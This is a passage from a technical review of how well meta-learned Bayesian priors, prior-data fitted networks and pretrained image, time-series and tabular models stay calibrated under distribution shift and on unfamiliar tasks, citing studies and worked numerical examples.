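Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021), in *Meta-Calibration*, tested a meta-learning system on inputs outside its training conditions. The system learns a level of label smoothing rather than a Bayesian prior. Label smoothing discourages confidence by training a classifier on softened labels. With ten classes and a smoothing level of 0.1, the target for the correct class is 0.91 instead of 1. The system chooses the level that gives the best calibration on separate validation images.

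The experiment used the CIFAR-10 image dataset with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, for 95 conditions in total. Of these, 22 were held out for testing, including every level of fog and motion blur. The classifier always learned from clean images, but one version set the smoothing level using validation images from the other 73 conditions.

| Validation images | Average ECE, 22 held-out conditions | ECE in the worst condition |
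|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13.8–14.4% | 51–59% |
| Corrupted | 9.4–10.1% | 36–40% |

The ranges cover two versions of the method, one with a single smoothing level for all classes and one with a separate level for each class. The versions tuned on clean images had an ECE of only 1.4–1.5% on clean test images, but this good calibration didn't carry over to corrupted images. Tuning on other corruptions reduced the average error by about 30%, but the worst condition remained very badly calibrated.

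Bohdal and colleagues caution that the benefit probably depends on whether the strengths of the shifts in training are representative of those in testing. Their caution is justified, since a fixed amount of smoothing can't suit both mild and severe corruption. Some held-out conditions were also fairly close to the training ones. For example, the JPEG test used only the highest level of compression, and the training set included the four lower levels.

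*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* tests a shift in time. Each model saw 10 to 20 observations of a patient from a 14-month period, then predicted one of ten disease scores at dates up to about four and a half years outside that period. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.64 for the standard meta-learner and 0.39 for the Bayesian one. These results come from simulated patients with a disease driven by brain lesions, not from people with Alzheimer's.

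The standard meta-learner is overconfident far from the observations because it uses piecewise linear units, so its outputs eventually change linearly as the prediction date moves away. The differences between the outputs for different disease scores then grow at a constant rate. If the outputs for two scores start equal and one rises by 0.5 a year relative to the other, after ten years the model favors that score over the other with a probability of 99.3%, even with no data from those years.

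The Bayesian version treats the weights in the last layer as uncertain, which makes the rate of drift uncertain too. If the rate has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability levels off at about 84%. This prevents complete certainty but doesn't make the prediction informative. In the simulation, the Bayesian version had a Brier score of 1.15 on distant dates (summed over all ten scores), compared with 1.44 for the standard one. Both did worse than assigning a probability of 10% to every disease score, which would have given a Brier score of 0.90.

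The results for real patients were less extreme. The models trained on brain scans from 2005–2008 and predicted one of three disease stages. The later test scans came from people who had earlier scans in the study. The table gives the ECE for these models and, for comparison, for single-task models that ignore each patient's history.

| Model | Same period as training | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
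| Single-task | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Single-task, Bayesian last layer | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Meta-learner | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Meta-learner, Bayesian last layer | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

All four models looked almost equally well calibrated on the training period, and the one that did best later was slightly worse than the others. A calibration test on familiar data would therefore have given no reason to prefer that model, which is the same problem Setlur and colleagues found for accuracy.

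Using the patient's history made a larger difference than the Bayesian layer. The evidence for the Bayesian layer in real patients is weak. On the 2016–2022 test set, it reduced the meta-learner's ECE from 0.22 to 0.18, but the log loss and Brier score didn't change. The ECE estimates are very noisy because that test set had 92 observations and the later one only 11, spread over 15 confidence bins. The researchers also set the width of the Bayesian prior using a small amount of data from outside the training period, which someone facing a new shift wouldn't have.

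### Unfamiliar tasks: a distant protein and a new question set

In one test of PACOH, Rothfuss and colleagues searched for peptides (short protein fragments) that bind strongly to a particular variant of an immune-system protein, a step in vaccine design. They deliberately chose the most genetically dissimilar variant for the test and learned the prior from five others. With this prior, the search came close to the best possible result among more than 800 peptides in fewer than ten trials. Searches with generic priors were still clearly behind after 50.

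This is encouraging evidence that a prior can help on a distant task, but it involves only one task and doesn't measure calibration. A search can succeed even if its intervals are badly calibrated, as long as the prior ranks the good candidates highly.

In *Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning for Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Snell and Griffiths (2025) measured calibration on a new task. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight language model, on 34 multiple-choice datasets. For each dataset, their method learns a distribution over changes to the model's weights, and a shared prior links these distributions. The new task was Winogrande, a set of commonsense questions not among the 34 datasets. Before testing, they briefly trained every model on about 20 Winogrande questions.

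| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 68.2% | 0.327 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one dataset at a time | 73.6% | 0.320 |
| Reptile, a non-Bayesian meta-learner | 73.5% | 0.370 |
| Bayesian meta-learner | 74.8% | 0.317 |

The Bayesian method did best on both measures, but its ECE was only 0.003 lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning, a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. Reptile was five points more accurate than the pretrained model but worse calibrated. PACOH's GP showed a similar pattern on the blood measurements.

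The table also somewhat overstates how well the trained models perform, because it reports the best score each one reached on the test dataset during training. The remaining error must come partly from underconfidence on some questions, because the pretrained model's ECE is above 0.318, the most that overconfidence alone can produce in a model that is right 68.2% of the time.

On Winogrande, the one new task, meta-learning a Bayesian prior improved accuracy but barely reduced the calibration error. Winogrande is unfamiliar only in its content, since it has the same multiple-choice format as the training datasets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they need more test datasets and models.

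## Do networks trained to imitate Bayesian inference still do so outside their training tasks?

The meta-learners in the experiments above estimated their priors from earlier tasks, but for a prior-data fitted network (PFN), researchers write the prior themselves as a program that generates artificial datasets. If the program is simple enough, they can compute the exact Bayesian prediction and check how closely the network matches it on familiar and unfamiliar data.

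### Training on simulated datasets

Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, describe how developers train PFNs for tables of data:

1. Draw a data-generating rule from the prior.
2. Generate rows from this rule and split them at random into labelled examples, called the context, and queries.
3. Give the network the context and the features of a query. The network outputs a probability distribution for the query's label.
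4. Compute the log loss using the true label.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, then start again with a new rule.

After training, the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a real table as the context and gets predictions in a single pass.

In the running example, each simulated dataset has a mean μ drawn from N(0, 1) and two measurements. The network takes the first, z, as input and predicts the second. Among simulated datasets with z close to 2, the means follow the posterior N(1, ½). Noise adds 1 to the variance, so the second measurements follow N(1, 1.5). Since z is its only input, the network has to give the same prediction for all of these datasets. Because log loss is strictly proper, the best prediction is N(1, 1.5), which is also the exact Bayesian prediction. The network learns it without being given μ or computing a posterior.

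The same argument works for every context, and gives

average loss = loss of the exact Bayesian + average KL(Bayesian prediction ‖ network's prediction).

The KL divergence is zero only when the two predictions agree, so the Bayesian prediction minimises the loss. A network that didn't use the prior and predicted N(z, 2) would have an average divergence of 0.14. Real networks don't reach zero, because their size and training data are finite and the optimisation is imperfect.

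### What training leaves open

The average in this formula covers only datasets that the simulator produces, so the loss doesn't constrain the network's output on any other dataset. In practice, it also doesn't constrain the output on datasets that are possible but extremely rare. Ten million simulated datasets from the running example would include, on average, only 0.15 with a first measurement beyond ±8. Bayes' rule still gives 10 ± 1.39 after a measurement of 20, but the network has had no training example to learn this from.

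*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) contrasts networks trained to imitate Bayesian inference with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard way to compute posteriors by sampling. A converged MCMC sampler gives the posterior for the assumed model, even if that model is wrong, so an analyst who questions the result can at least look for the assumption responsible. But a network's output on unfamiliar data may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

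Whether a network still imitates Bayesian inference on a new task depends on the dataset it receives rather than the task itself. Suppose the prior excludes means above 3 and a new task has a mean of 3.5. If the measurement is 2.5, which is also common in tasks the prior allows, a well-trained network will give nearly the exact Bayesian answer, which rules out the true mean. If the measurement is 20, the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

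### Five sources of error

Hülskamp and colleagues, in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, compare a PFN in deployment with an oracle that knows the rule behind every task. If the prior can generate a share λ of the deployment tasks, at whatever frequency, the PFN's extra log loss is

coverage + λ × (amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support.

To see the size of each term, suppose an exact Bayesian with the prior N(0, 1) gets one measurement per task and predicts the next. In deployment, 90% of tasks have means drawn from N(0, 4). The other 10% have means drawn from N(0, 1), but their noise has a standard deviation of 3, which the prior excludes.

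| Term | What it measures | Contribution here |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Distance from the excluded tasks to the closest tasks that the prior allows | 0.29 |
| Amortisation | Distance between the network and the exact Bayesian, on tasks from the training prior | 0 |
| Context | Loss to the exact Bayesian from having little data on each task, averaged over the training prior | 0.18 |
| Transport | Extra loss if deployment favours tasks that the network predicts badly | 0.23 |
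| Off-support | Loss on excluded tasks, relative to the closest allowed tasks | −0.05 |

The amortisation term is zero because the predictor is exact. It would be 0.13 for the network that predicts N(z, 2). The context term falls to 0.04 with ten measurements per task instead of one.

Only the transport and off-support terms can be negative. If the 90% had means from N(0, 0.25), closer to zero than in training, transport would be −0.06. Off-support happens to be negative here because the Bayesian predictor uses a variance of 1.5, which fits the noisier data slightly better than the closest allowed task's noise variance of 1. A network that adjusted for the extra noise could do better still.

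More training on the same prior directly targets only amortisation error. Coverage error doesn't depend on the network, so reducing it requires a different prior. Transport and off-support errors depend on the network, but developers can't train against them without knowing the deployment tasks. Nobody has yet measured coverage, transport or off-support error for PFNs on real data, although these make up the part of the error that matters most on a novel task. Hülskamp and colleagues cite several attempts in 2026 to score synthetic priors by their distance from real datasets, which had limited success.

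### How closely a network matches the exact answer

Amortisation is easier to measure, at least for a simple prior. The priors behind current tabular PFNs generate data from random causal graphs, and their posteriors are too complex to compute. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore used a simpler prior, in which small neural networks with random weights assign one of two labels to rows with up to eight features. They trained versions of TabICLv2, an open PFN, on this prior from scratch. For each of several hundred test tasks with four features, they ran 24 long MCMC chains to approximate the exact answer.

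On data like the training data, the PFN came very close to this reference, which was still slightly better. A tenth of the inputs accounted for most of the remaining gap, contributing 60–66% of the total divergence with 64 examples in the context and over 80% with 1,024 or more. With 4,096 examples, the PFN's prediction fell outside the range of the 24 chains' predictions for over a third of inputs.

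Even so, the PFN was well calibrated on average. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when stated probabilities are neither too extreme nor too cautious, was within 0.03 of 1 for contexts of 64 or more. A test of average calibration would therefore have missed its departures from the posterior. In a regression version, the PFN was less accurate than the reference on tasks with little noise, but its predictions were wider there.

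Hülskamp and colleagues then multiplied all the features by 1.5, 2 or 3 but drew the labels from the same random networks as in training, so the exact Bayesian prediction under the original prior was still correct. But the PFN's gap from the reference grew with the scaling factor for every context of at least 64 examples. With 4,096 examples, it exceeded the reference's own gap from an oracle given the labelling rule. This is the clearest evidence that a PFN can stop imitating Bayesian inference when the prior over rules is right and only the inputs are unusual.

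### Disagreement between networks

Developers have no reference to compare a production PFN with, but they can train several networks on the same prior and see where the networks disagree. Hülskamp and colleagues trained groups of four small networks that differed only in their random seeds and simulated data. More training data kept reducing the loss at about the expected rate, but disagreement levelled off after about 10,000 datasets. Beyond that point, the share of real test cases on which two TabICLv2 networks predicted different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. In a separate comparison, a sixfold increase in model size reduced that share from 7.5% to 5.9%.

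Averaging the networks' predictions removes some of this error. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct label, their log losses are 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40, but the averaged prediction of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36. The averaged prediction's loss is never higher than the networks' mean loss, even on excluded tasks, and it is lower whenever they assign the correct label different probabilities.

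The ensemble of eight full-size networks beat its average member on all 51 datasets of the TabArena benchmark. The improvement was small, about 0.8% in average log score on another collection of 170 classification datasets. Training the members further didn't remove it. Four networks gave about 85% of the benefit of eight. Hülskamp and colleagues also tried sampling many sets of weights around each trained network, which takes less compute than training new ones, but this added at most 0.42% to an ensemble's score.

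Two full-size networks disagreed more on data outside the prior's range. The median share of cases on which they chose different classes was 1.0% on 30 ordinary datasets and 2.2% on 38 unusual ones, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.06). A more sensitive measure of disagreement, based on the full predicted probabilities, was four times as high on the unusual datasets, and that increase was statistically clear. But 33 of the 38 datasets counted as unusual because they had more features, rows or classes than the training range covered, so the results are little evidence about tables of ordinary size that follow an unfamiliar rule.

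Disagreement among networks also can't reveal errors that they all share. If the prior excludes means above 3, every network trained on it learns to rule out a mean of 3.5, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

### When departing from Bayes helps

Controlled studies of in-context learning, in which a network picks up a task from examples in its input, show that departures from Bayesian inference can also be useful. If the prior gives the true task zero probability, exact Bayesian inference can never identify it, but a network that hasn't learned to apply its prior exactly might.

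In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on limited sets of linear regression tasks. As Hülskamp and colleagues recount, transformers that saw few tasks matched the Bayesian answer under a prior containing only those tasks. Above a threshold number of tasks, they matched the Bayesian answer for the wider family the tasks came from. An exact Bayesian with the narrower prior would have kept choosing among the training tasks. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) put the number of tasks needed in the thousands for contexts of 16 or 64 examples.

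All of those test tasks came from the same family as the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues, in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left part of the family out of training. Each task was a linear function of ten inputs, defined by a weight vector of length 1, or equivalently a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained each transformer on directions within a certain angle of a fixed axis, then tested it on directions up to 180 degrees from that axis.

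Transformers trained on directions from a cone narrower than about 120° did well only on directions inside or near the cone. Those trained on wider cones did about equally well in every direction. With noisy labels, the threshold rose to about 135°. For any cone short of the full sphere, an exact Bayesian with the same training prior could at best have picked the direction inside the cone closest to the true one.

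This is less generalisation than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, a 120° cone already contains 94% of all directions, and a 135° cone contains over 99%. A transformer trained on a 90° cone, which contains half of all directions, still failed on the opposite side. Some generalisation did appear from 45° upwards, though, and a 45° cone contains less than 1% of directions. The narrowly trained transformers also beat ordinary least squares within their cones when they had few examples, which is the usual benefit of a strong prior.

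Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found that transformers generalised much worse when the scale of the tasks changed. They trained the transformers on noiseless polynomials with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then drew the test coefficients from wider ranges. The table gives the mean squared error for straight lines. The last column, derived from the test distributions, is for comparison.

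| Range of test coefficients | Transformer | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.44 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 4.0 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.3 | 11 |
| −10 to 10 | 27 | 44 |

Least squares makes no error in any row, because two noiseless points determine a line. In a separate test with ten-dimensional nonlinear functions, widening the input range also degraded predictions.

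Naim and colleagues trace part of the failure to the transformer's last normalisation layer. This layer rescales the internal values from which the network computes its output, so predictions can't exceed a fixed limit regardless of the examples. But a transformer trained without that layer still failed on larger coefficients. Naim and colleagues also found a problem in the attention mechanism, which can concentrate on a few of the examples when the test data differ from the training data.

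These results are compatible with those of Goddard and colleagues, whose new tasks used weight vectors that pointed in new directions but had the same length as those in training, so the outputs stayed on a familiar scale. In another test, their transformers trained on cones of at least 45° also generalized to weight vectors shorter than any in training. The two studies suggest that a network can generalize to new directions once it has been trained on enough others, but has trouble with values larger than those in training. Both measured the error of single predictions, so they don't show whether the networks' uncertainty estimates would have been higher when their predictions failed.

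A designer can reduce the problem by simulating more extreme tasks. Azizian and Hasan prove that the error of an exact Bayesian after T examples has a leading term proportional to log(1/π)/T, where π is the prior density at the true task. For a normal prior, doubling the distance of a remote task from the centre quadruples this term. For a heavy-tailed Student-t prior, doubling the distance adds only a constant to the numerator. In experiments on linear regression with unlimited training tasks, transformers trained on heavier tails did worse under small shifts and better under large ones. With few training tasks, the advantage under large shifts disappeared because a heavy-tailed distribution takes more samples to learn.

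### When a scientific simulator is wrong

Scientists use the same training method to estimate the parameters of simulators, such as models of dynamical systems. The network learns from pairs of parameters and simulated data, then outputs a posterior over the parameters given real observations. The method doesn't require a formula for the likelihood, the probability of the data given the parameters. The prior here includes everything the simulator assumes, so if the simulator omits a real process, the real observations come from a task that the prior excludes.

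Kühmichel and colleagues warn that if the mismatch is severe, the network's output may drift away from the posterior of the assumed model and come to reflect the training data and the network's architecture. Simulation-based calibration takes little extra compute with a trained network, which can analyse hundreds of simulated datasets very quickly, but the check can't detect a wrong simulator.

Their software also lets users vary the prior after training. During training, the network gets an extra input, such as the width of the prior, and learns the answer for each value. A scientist can then see immediately how much a conclusion depends on that width, but can't use this method to check assumptions that nobody thought to vary.

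Another method, self-consistency training, uses an identity that follows from Bayes' rule:

probability of the data = prior density × likelihood / posterior density.

The left side doesn't depend on the parameters, so the right side must be the same at every parameter value. Kühmichel and colleagues use the identity to compare models and point out that any variation in the right side measures the networks' approximation error. Self-consistency training adds that variation to the loss. This added term doesn't require the true parameters, so training can use real observations as well as simulated ones.

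Suppose that after a measurement of 20 in the running example, a network outputs N(18, ½). The logarithm of the right side then changes by 16 for each unit of μ, so the output can't be the posterior. Self-consistency training removes this variation by moving the output to N(10, ½), the exact posterior under the prior N(0, 1). If the true mean is 20, this makes the estimate much worse. The training makes the network follow Bayes' rule again, but it doesn't correct a wrong prior or simulator. It also requires a likelihood that can be evaluated, and a likelihood learned from the same simulations may itself be wrong on unfamiliar data.

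### Measuring the uncertainty of a fixed network

Users of a published PFN usually can't retrain it, so several methods are designed to get more information from the existing network. One use of these methods is to separate noise from uncertainty about the average, which a PFN combines when it predicts the next outcome. In the running example, the prediction after a measurement of 2 has a variance of 1.5, of which 1 is noise and 0.5 is uncertainty about μ, but users can't tell this from the prediction alone.

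A martingale posterior recovers the split by simulating future measurements. It draws a measurement from the prediction, adds it to the data, predicts again, and repeats. The average of the measurements in a very long run is one possible value of μ, and many runs give a distribution over μ. With exact Bayesian predictions, this distribution is the posterior, N(1, ½).

The procedure assumes that predictions stay the same on average as the network conditions on data it generated itself. Falck and colleagues found that language models violate this assumption on longer runs. The procedure also requires many slow passes through the network. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, therefore use the PFN only for the first prediction, then update it with a simple formula that satisfies the assumption. On simulated data,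 their nominal 90% intervals had roughly correct coverage, though it dropped as low as about 80% for the smallest datasets.

The result depends heavily on that first prediction. Coverage fell when Nagler and Rügamer artificially narrowed it and rose when they widened it. A wrong prior has a similar effect. After a measurement of 5, the exact prediction under the prior N(0, 1) is N(2.5, 1.5), and the martingale posterior gives 2.5 ± 1.39 for the mean, the same interval as before, which still misses a true mean of 5.

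Their test on eight real datasets couldn't have revealed such an error. The true quantiles of these datasets are unknown, so they substituted the predictions of a second PFN with four times as much data. For an upper quantile, the intervals contained these predictions 72% to 99% of the time, better than the 40–90% of a standard bootstrap, which reruns the network on resampled data. But if the prior biases both PFNs in the same direction, the interval can contain the second PFN's prediction and still miss the true quantile.

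TabCUQ measures how much error a small context might cause in a PFN's estimate of an average outcome. In one example, Shi and colleagues estimated the effect of a job-training programme on income earned before the programme began. The true effect is zero, but the estimates ranged from −676 to 952 dollars across 20 random contexts. TabCUQ allows for both this variation and the bias that can remain after averaging over many contexts.

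1. Predict each outcome in the context from the other rows, without using that row's own outcome. Compute the prediction errors and subtract their average.
2. Flip the sign of each error at random, add the errors back to the predictions, and rerun the network on these altered outcomes. Repeat this at least 100 times.
3. Take the standard deviation of the new estimates as the measure of variation.
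4. Take the largest gap between a new estimate and the original one as an allowance for bias.
5. Report the original estimate ± (1.96 standard deviations + the allowance).

In eight simulated settings, nominal 95% intervals without the allowance had coverage of 68–95% at inputs far from the centre of the data. With the allowance, coverage was 97–100%, and the intervals were about twice as wide as they would be if the bias and variance were known. On seven real datasets, the intervals nearly always contained the predictions of conventional models fitted to much larger samples. These models are a better check than another PFN because they don't share the PFN's prior. The proof of coverage applies only to kernel regression, which is a much simpler method than a PFN.

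The allowance can cover some of the bias from a wrong prior. With the prior N(0, 1) and ten measurements that average 5, a TabCUQ interval would be about 4.5 ± 1.8, which contains the true mean of 5. But ignoring the prior gives a much shorter interval, 5 ± 0.62.

The allowance fails if the prior excludes means above 3. With 100 measurements that average 5, the original estimate is just below 3 and the TabCUQ interval runs from about 2.6 to 3.4. The measurements exceed the predictions by 2 on average, which is overwhelming evidence against the prior, but TabCUQ subtracts this average difference before it alters the data. It therefore measures how the network responds to outcomes centred on the network's own predictions, which fit the prior.

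## How well calibrated are pretrained image, time-series and tabular models under shift?

Nobody can write down the prior of a model pretrained on web images or thousands of time series, so researchers can't compare its predictions with an exact Bayesian answer, as they can for a simple PFN. They can only check its predicted probabilities against known outcomes. Most of these tests keep the task and change the inputs, for example by blurring images, so they measure within-task shift. Tests on new classes or new time series come closer to testing the model on a new task.

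### Underconfident image models

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer image classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, Swin and a Vision Transformer) on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The newer ones were underconfident on ordinary test photographs, whereas earlier studies had mostly found such networks overconfident. ConvNeXt got 86.2% of images right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer got 81.8% right with an ECE of 0.038.

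The models' calibration ranking changed under shift. On ImageNet-V2, a later set of photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On artificially corrupted photographs, the newer models' ECE fell as the corruption got worse, even though their accuracy dropped.

This happens because shift usually reduces accuracy more than confidence. For example, if a model is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%, and a shift lowers these to 75% and 72%, the gap shrinks from nine points to three. A model that starts with 82% accuracy and 84% confidence and has the same two drops ends up at 71% and 79%, so its gap grows from two points to eight. The first model is better calibrated after the shift only because it started out underconfident, since both models'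 confidence fell by the same amount. The newer ImageNet models also had some real advantage, because the gap between their confidence and accuracy changed less than it did for the older models.

### What recalibration does under shift

Temperature scaling, the most common remedy for miscalibration, can remove that margin. It divides a classifier's scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, and the constant is chosen to best fit held-out labelled examples. With two classes whose scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring class has a probability of 73%. Dividing the scores by 0.5 raises this to 88%.

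On ordinary photographs, temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.094 to 0.016. But the method divides the logits for every image by the same constant, which is fitted on familiar data. On the most heavily corrupted images, it increased EVA's ECE by 0.034, and the more flexible recalibration methods tested by Hekler and colleagues also worsened EVA's calibration. ResNet and the Vision Transformer still benefited under shift, as you would expect for overconfident models, which need lower confidence anyway.

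Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested calibration under real shifts in eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains, wildlife cameras in new places, and drawings instead of photographs. Of their 420 models, some started from random weights and others from broadly pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2. The pretrained group was better calibrated under shift whichever recalibration method they used, and after a further comparison they attributed the gain to pretraining rather than model size.

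This is firmer evidence for broad pretraining than the ImageNet comparison. In that comparison, the Vision Transformer had also been pretrained on a larger image collection, but its calibration worsened under shift, as did that of the other older models. Hekler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of pretraining, architecture and training recipe.

For single models, the most reliable remedy was to add unrelated images to the examples used for recalibration. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary images. These photographs belong to none of the classes, so including them presumably lowers the model's confidence on all images. That would explain why the method helped with mammograms as well as animals, and why it sometimes made calibration on familiar images much worse.

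Averaging the predictions of three models also improved calibration. The best results overall came from averaging pretrained models after temperature-scaling each one. Models tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images, and averaging conflicting predictions lowers confidence, so an ensemble can adjust its confidence for each image, while temperature scaling applies the same constant to all of them. Adding texture images to an ensemble's recalibration data often made its calibration worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered confidence enough.

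### Classes left out of the tuning data

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the candidate classes, so it needs no labelled examples of a class. Users often adapt it with prompt tuning methods such as CoOp and KgCoOp, which learn a few artificial words to put before each class name. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) tuned CLIP on some of the classes in each of 11 datasets, using 16 images per class, and tested it on those classes and on the rest.

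| Model | ECE, tuned classes | ECE, other classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 3.58% | 4.43% |
| CoOp | 6.35% | 12.45% |
| CoOp with temperature scaling | 2.96% | 9.45% |
| CoOp with Sharifdeen and colleagues' method | 2.93% | 4.79% |
| KgCoOp | 6.02% | 3.71% |

CoOp raised accuracy on the tuned classes from 69.5% to 81.0% but lowered it on the others from 74.3% to 68.3%. The tuned model was underconfident on the tuned classes and overconfident on the others, and no single temperature can correct both. Sharifdeen and colleagues' method penalises changes to the average and spread of CLIP's class representations and keeps the margins between classes large and even. It brought ECE on the other classes almost back to that of untuned CLIP. KgCoOp, which keeps the tuned prompts close to hand-written ones, had slightly lower ECE on those classes than untuned CLIP. The harm therefore comes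 from letting a few examples move the model far from its broad prior, and it is largely avoidable.

### Satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on data from the right field is safer than pretraining on everyday photographs for models that analyze satellite and aerial images. They first checked 152 papers on pretrained models for such images and found that none reported a calibration measurement.

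They then tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and the other used random filters. They trained the same simple classifier on top of each encoder, using clean images from four datasets, and added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

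| | Satellite pretraining | Photograph pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean images | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| ECE, clean images | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| ECE, cloud at level 3 | 0.400 | 0.241 |
| ECE, cloud at level 3, after temperature scaling | 0.403 | 0.251 |

The satellite group had the higher ECE for every kind and level of corruption, always because of overconfidence. The tests were severe, with level 3 cloud reducing average accuracy from 84% to 34%, but a calibrated classifier would still assign low confidence to its predictions when cloud hides the ground.

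Calibration on clean images was almost useless for choosing an encoder for cloudy images. Lehmann and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.07 between ECE on clean images and ECE under level 3 cloud, which means the encoder with the lower ECE on clean images also had the lower ECE under cloud in only about 53% of pairs. For accuracy, the figure was about 70%. The rankings at cloud levels 3 and 5 agreed for 86% of pairs, so a test with moderate cloud would have helped in choosing an encoder for heavy cloud. It would have helped less with blur, where the best encoder under cloud was only average. With 16 encoders, each of these correlations is imprecise, but the rankings became less reliable as severity increased for all three kinds of corruption.

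Cutting the labelled training data from 75% of the available images to 1% had a similar effect. The accuracy ranking stayed fairly stable (a correlation of 0.75), but the calibration ranking mostly didn't (0.28).

The satellite models may have been overconfident because their internal representations changed less when the images were corrupted, so the classifier on top got nearly the same input as before and stayed confident. About 14% of the satellite group's predictions were wrong and highly confident on images whose representation had moved more than usual, compared with 6% for the photograph group. This evidence is correlational, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had a stable representation but was the least overconfident of all by this measure. The two groups also differed in architecture and size.

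Other remedies helped only partly. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process (GP) roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Ensembles of five classifiers left most of the error in place. Letting the model skip the 10% of images it was least confident about, which improves accuracy on clean data, barely improved it under severe corruption.

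### Time series: good averages and long horizons

Pretrained forecasting models take the recent history of any series, such as hourly electricity demand, and predict its future without further training. In another paper called *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five of these models on six datasets, including product reviews, blood glucose and crime. They measured calibration error as the average gap between a quantile's level and the share of outcomes below that quantile. If 17% of outcomes fall below a model's 10% quantile, the gap for that quantile is 0.07.

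The error was close to or below 0.05 on every dataset except monthly patent counts, where all the models were overconfident. On the other datasets, the pretrained models were not consistently over- or underconfident, while two conventional models fitted to each dataset were underconfident. Adler and colleagues suggest this is because the developers trained the forecasting models with a loss that rewards correct quantiles. They left the effect of distribution shift to future work.

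Distant forecasts were an exception. Adler and colleagues found that every model that reused its own forecasts was overconfident at long range. Many models predict only a limited number of steps at once, so to go further they add their own forecasts to the history and predict again. Suppose a series changes at each step by an independent, normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After 100 steps, its value has a standard deviation of 10. A model that predicts one step at a time and feeds back its median forecast as if it were a real observation will still give an 80% interval of ±1.28 at step 100, which contains the outcome only about 10% of the time. Feeding back many random samples instead of one median preserves more of the uncertainty. In their tests, this was better calibrated than feeding back a fixed set of quantiles, but still overconfident at long range.

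Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, found very large errors of this kind. One of their datasets is a per-second count of vehicles at a Romanian road junction. When forecasting ten seconds ahead, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 were almost perfectly calibrated. At 1,800 seconds, their 80% intervals contained only 7% and 24% of outcomes. Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within six points of 80% at every horizon.

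The researchers attribute the difference to architecture, but the way each model extends its forecasts may also explain it. According to Adler and colleagues, TimesFM feeds back a single forecast and Moirai 2.0 a set of quantiles, while TiRex doesn't need to feed anything back. Toto, which feeds back random samples, was only seven points off. The figures for the 1,800-second horizon are also less reliable than they look, because the dataset covers about two hours and the study's procedure yields just two test windows.

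Short-term forecasts also have calibration problems, which averages can hide. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests 14 models on 55 short-term forecasting datasets. It measures calibration error pooled over all forecasts, separately for each step ahead, and separately for each combination of step and predicted value.

| Model | Pooled | By step | By step and predicted value |
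|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

The pooled errors of the better models are close to those that Adler and colleagues found, so the studies largely agree on the measurement. But pooling lets intervals that are too wide in one place cancel intervals that are too narrow in another, just as averaging coverage across tasks does. For example, when one of the Moirai models predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Smaller groups give noisier estimates, which accounts for part of the increase across the columns, but for most combinations of model and dataset the increase was larger than noise would explain. Sundial's intervals were simply too narrow, with its 80% intervals containing only 40% of outcomes.

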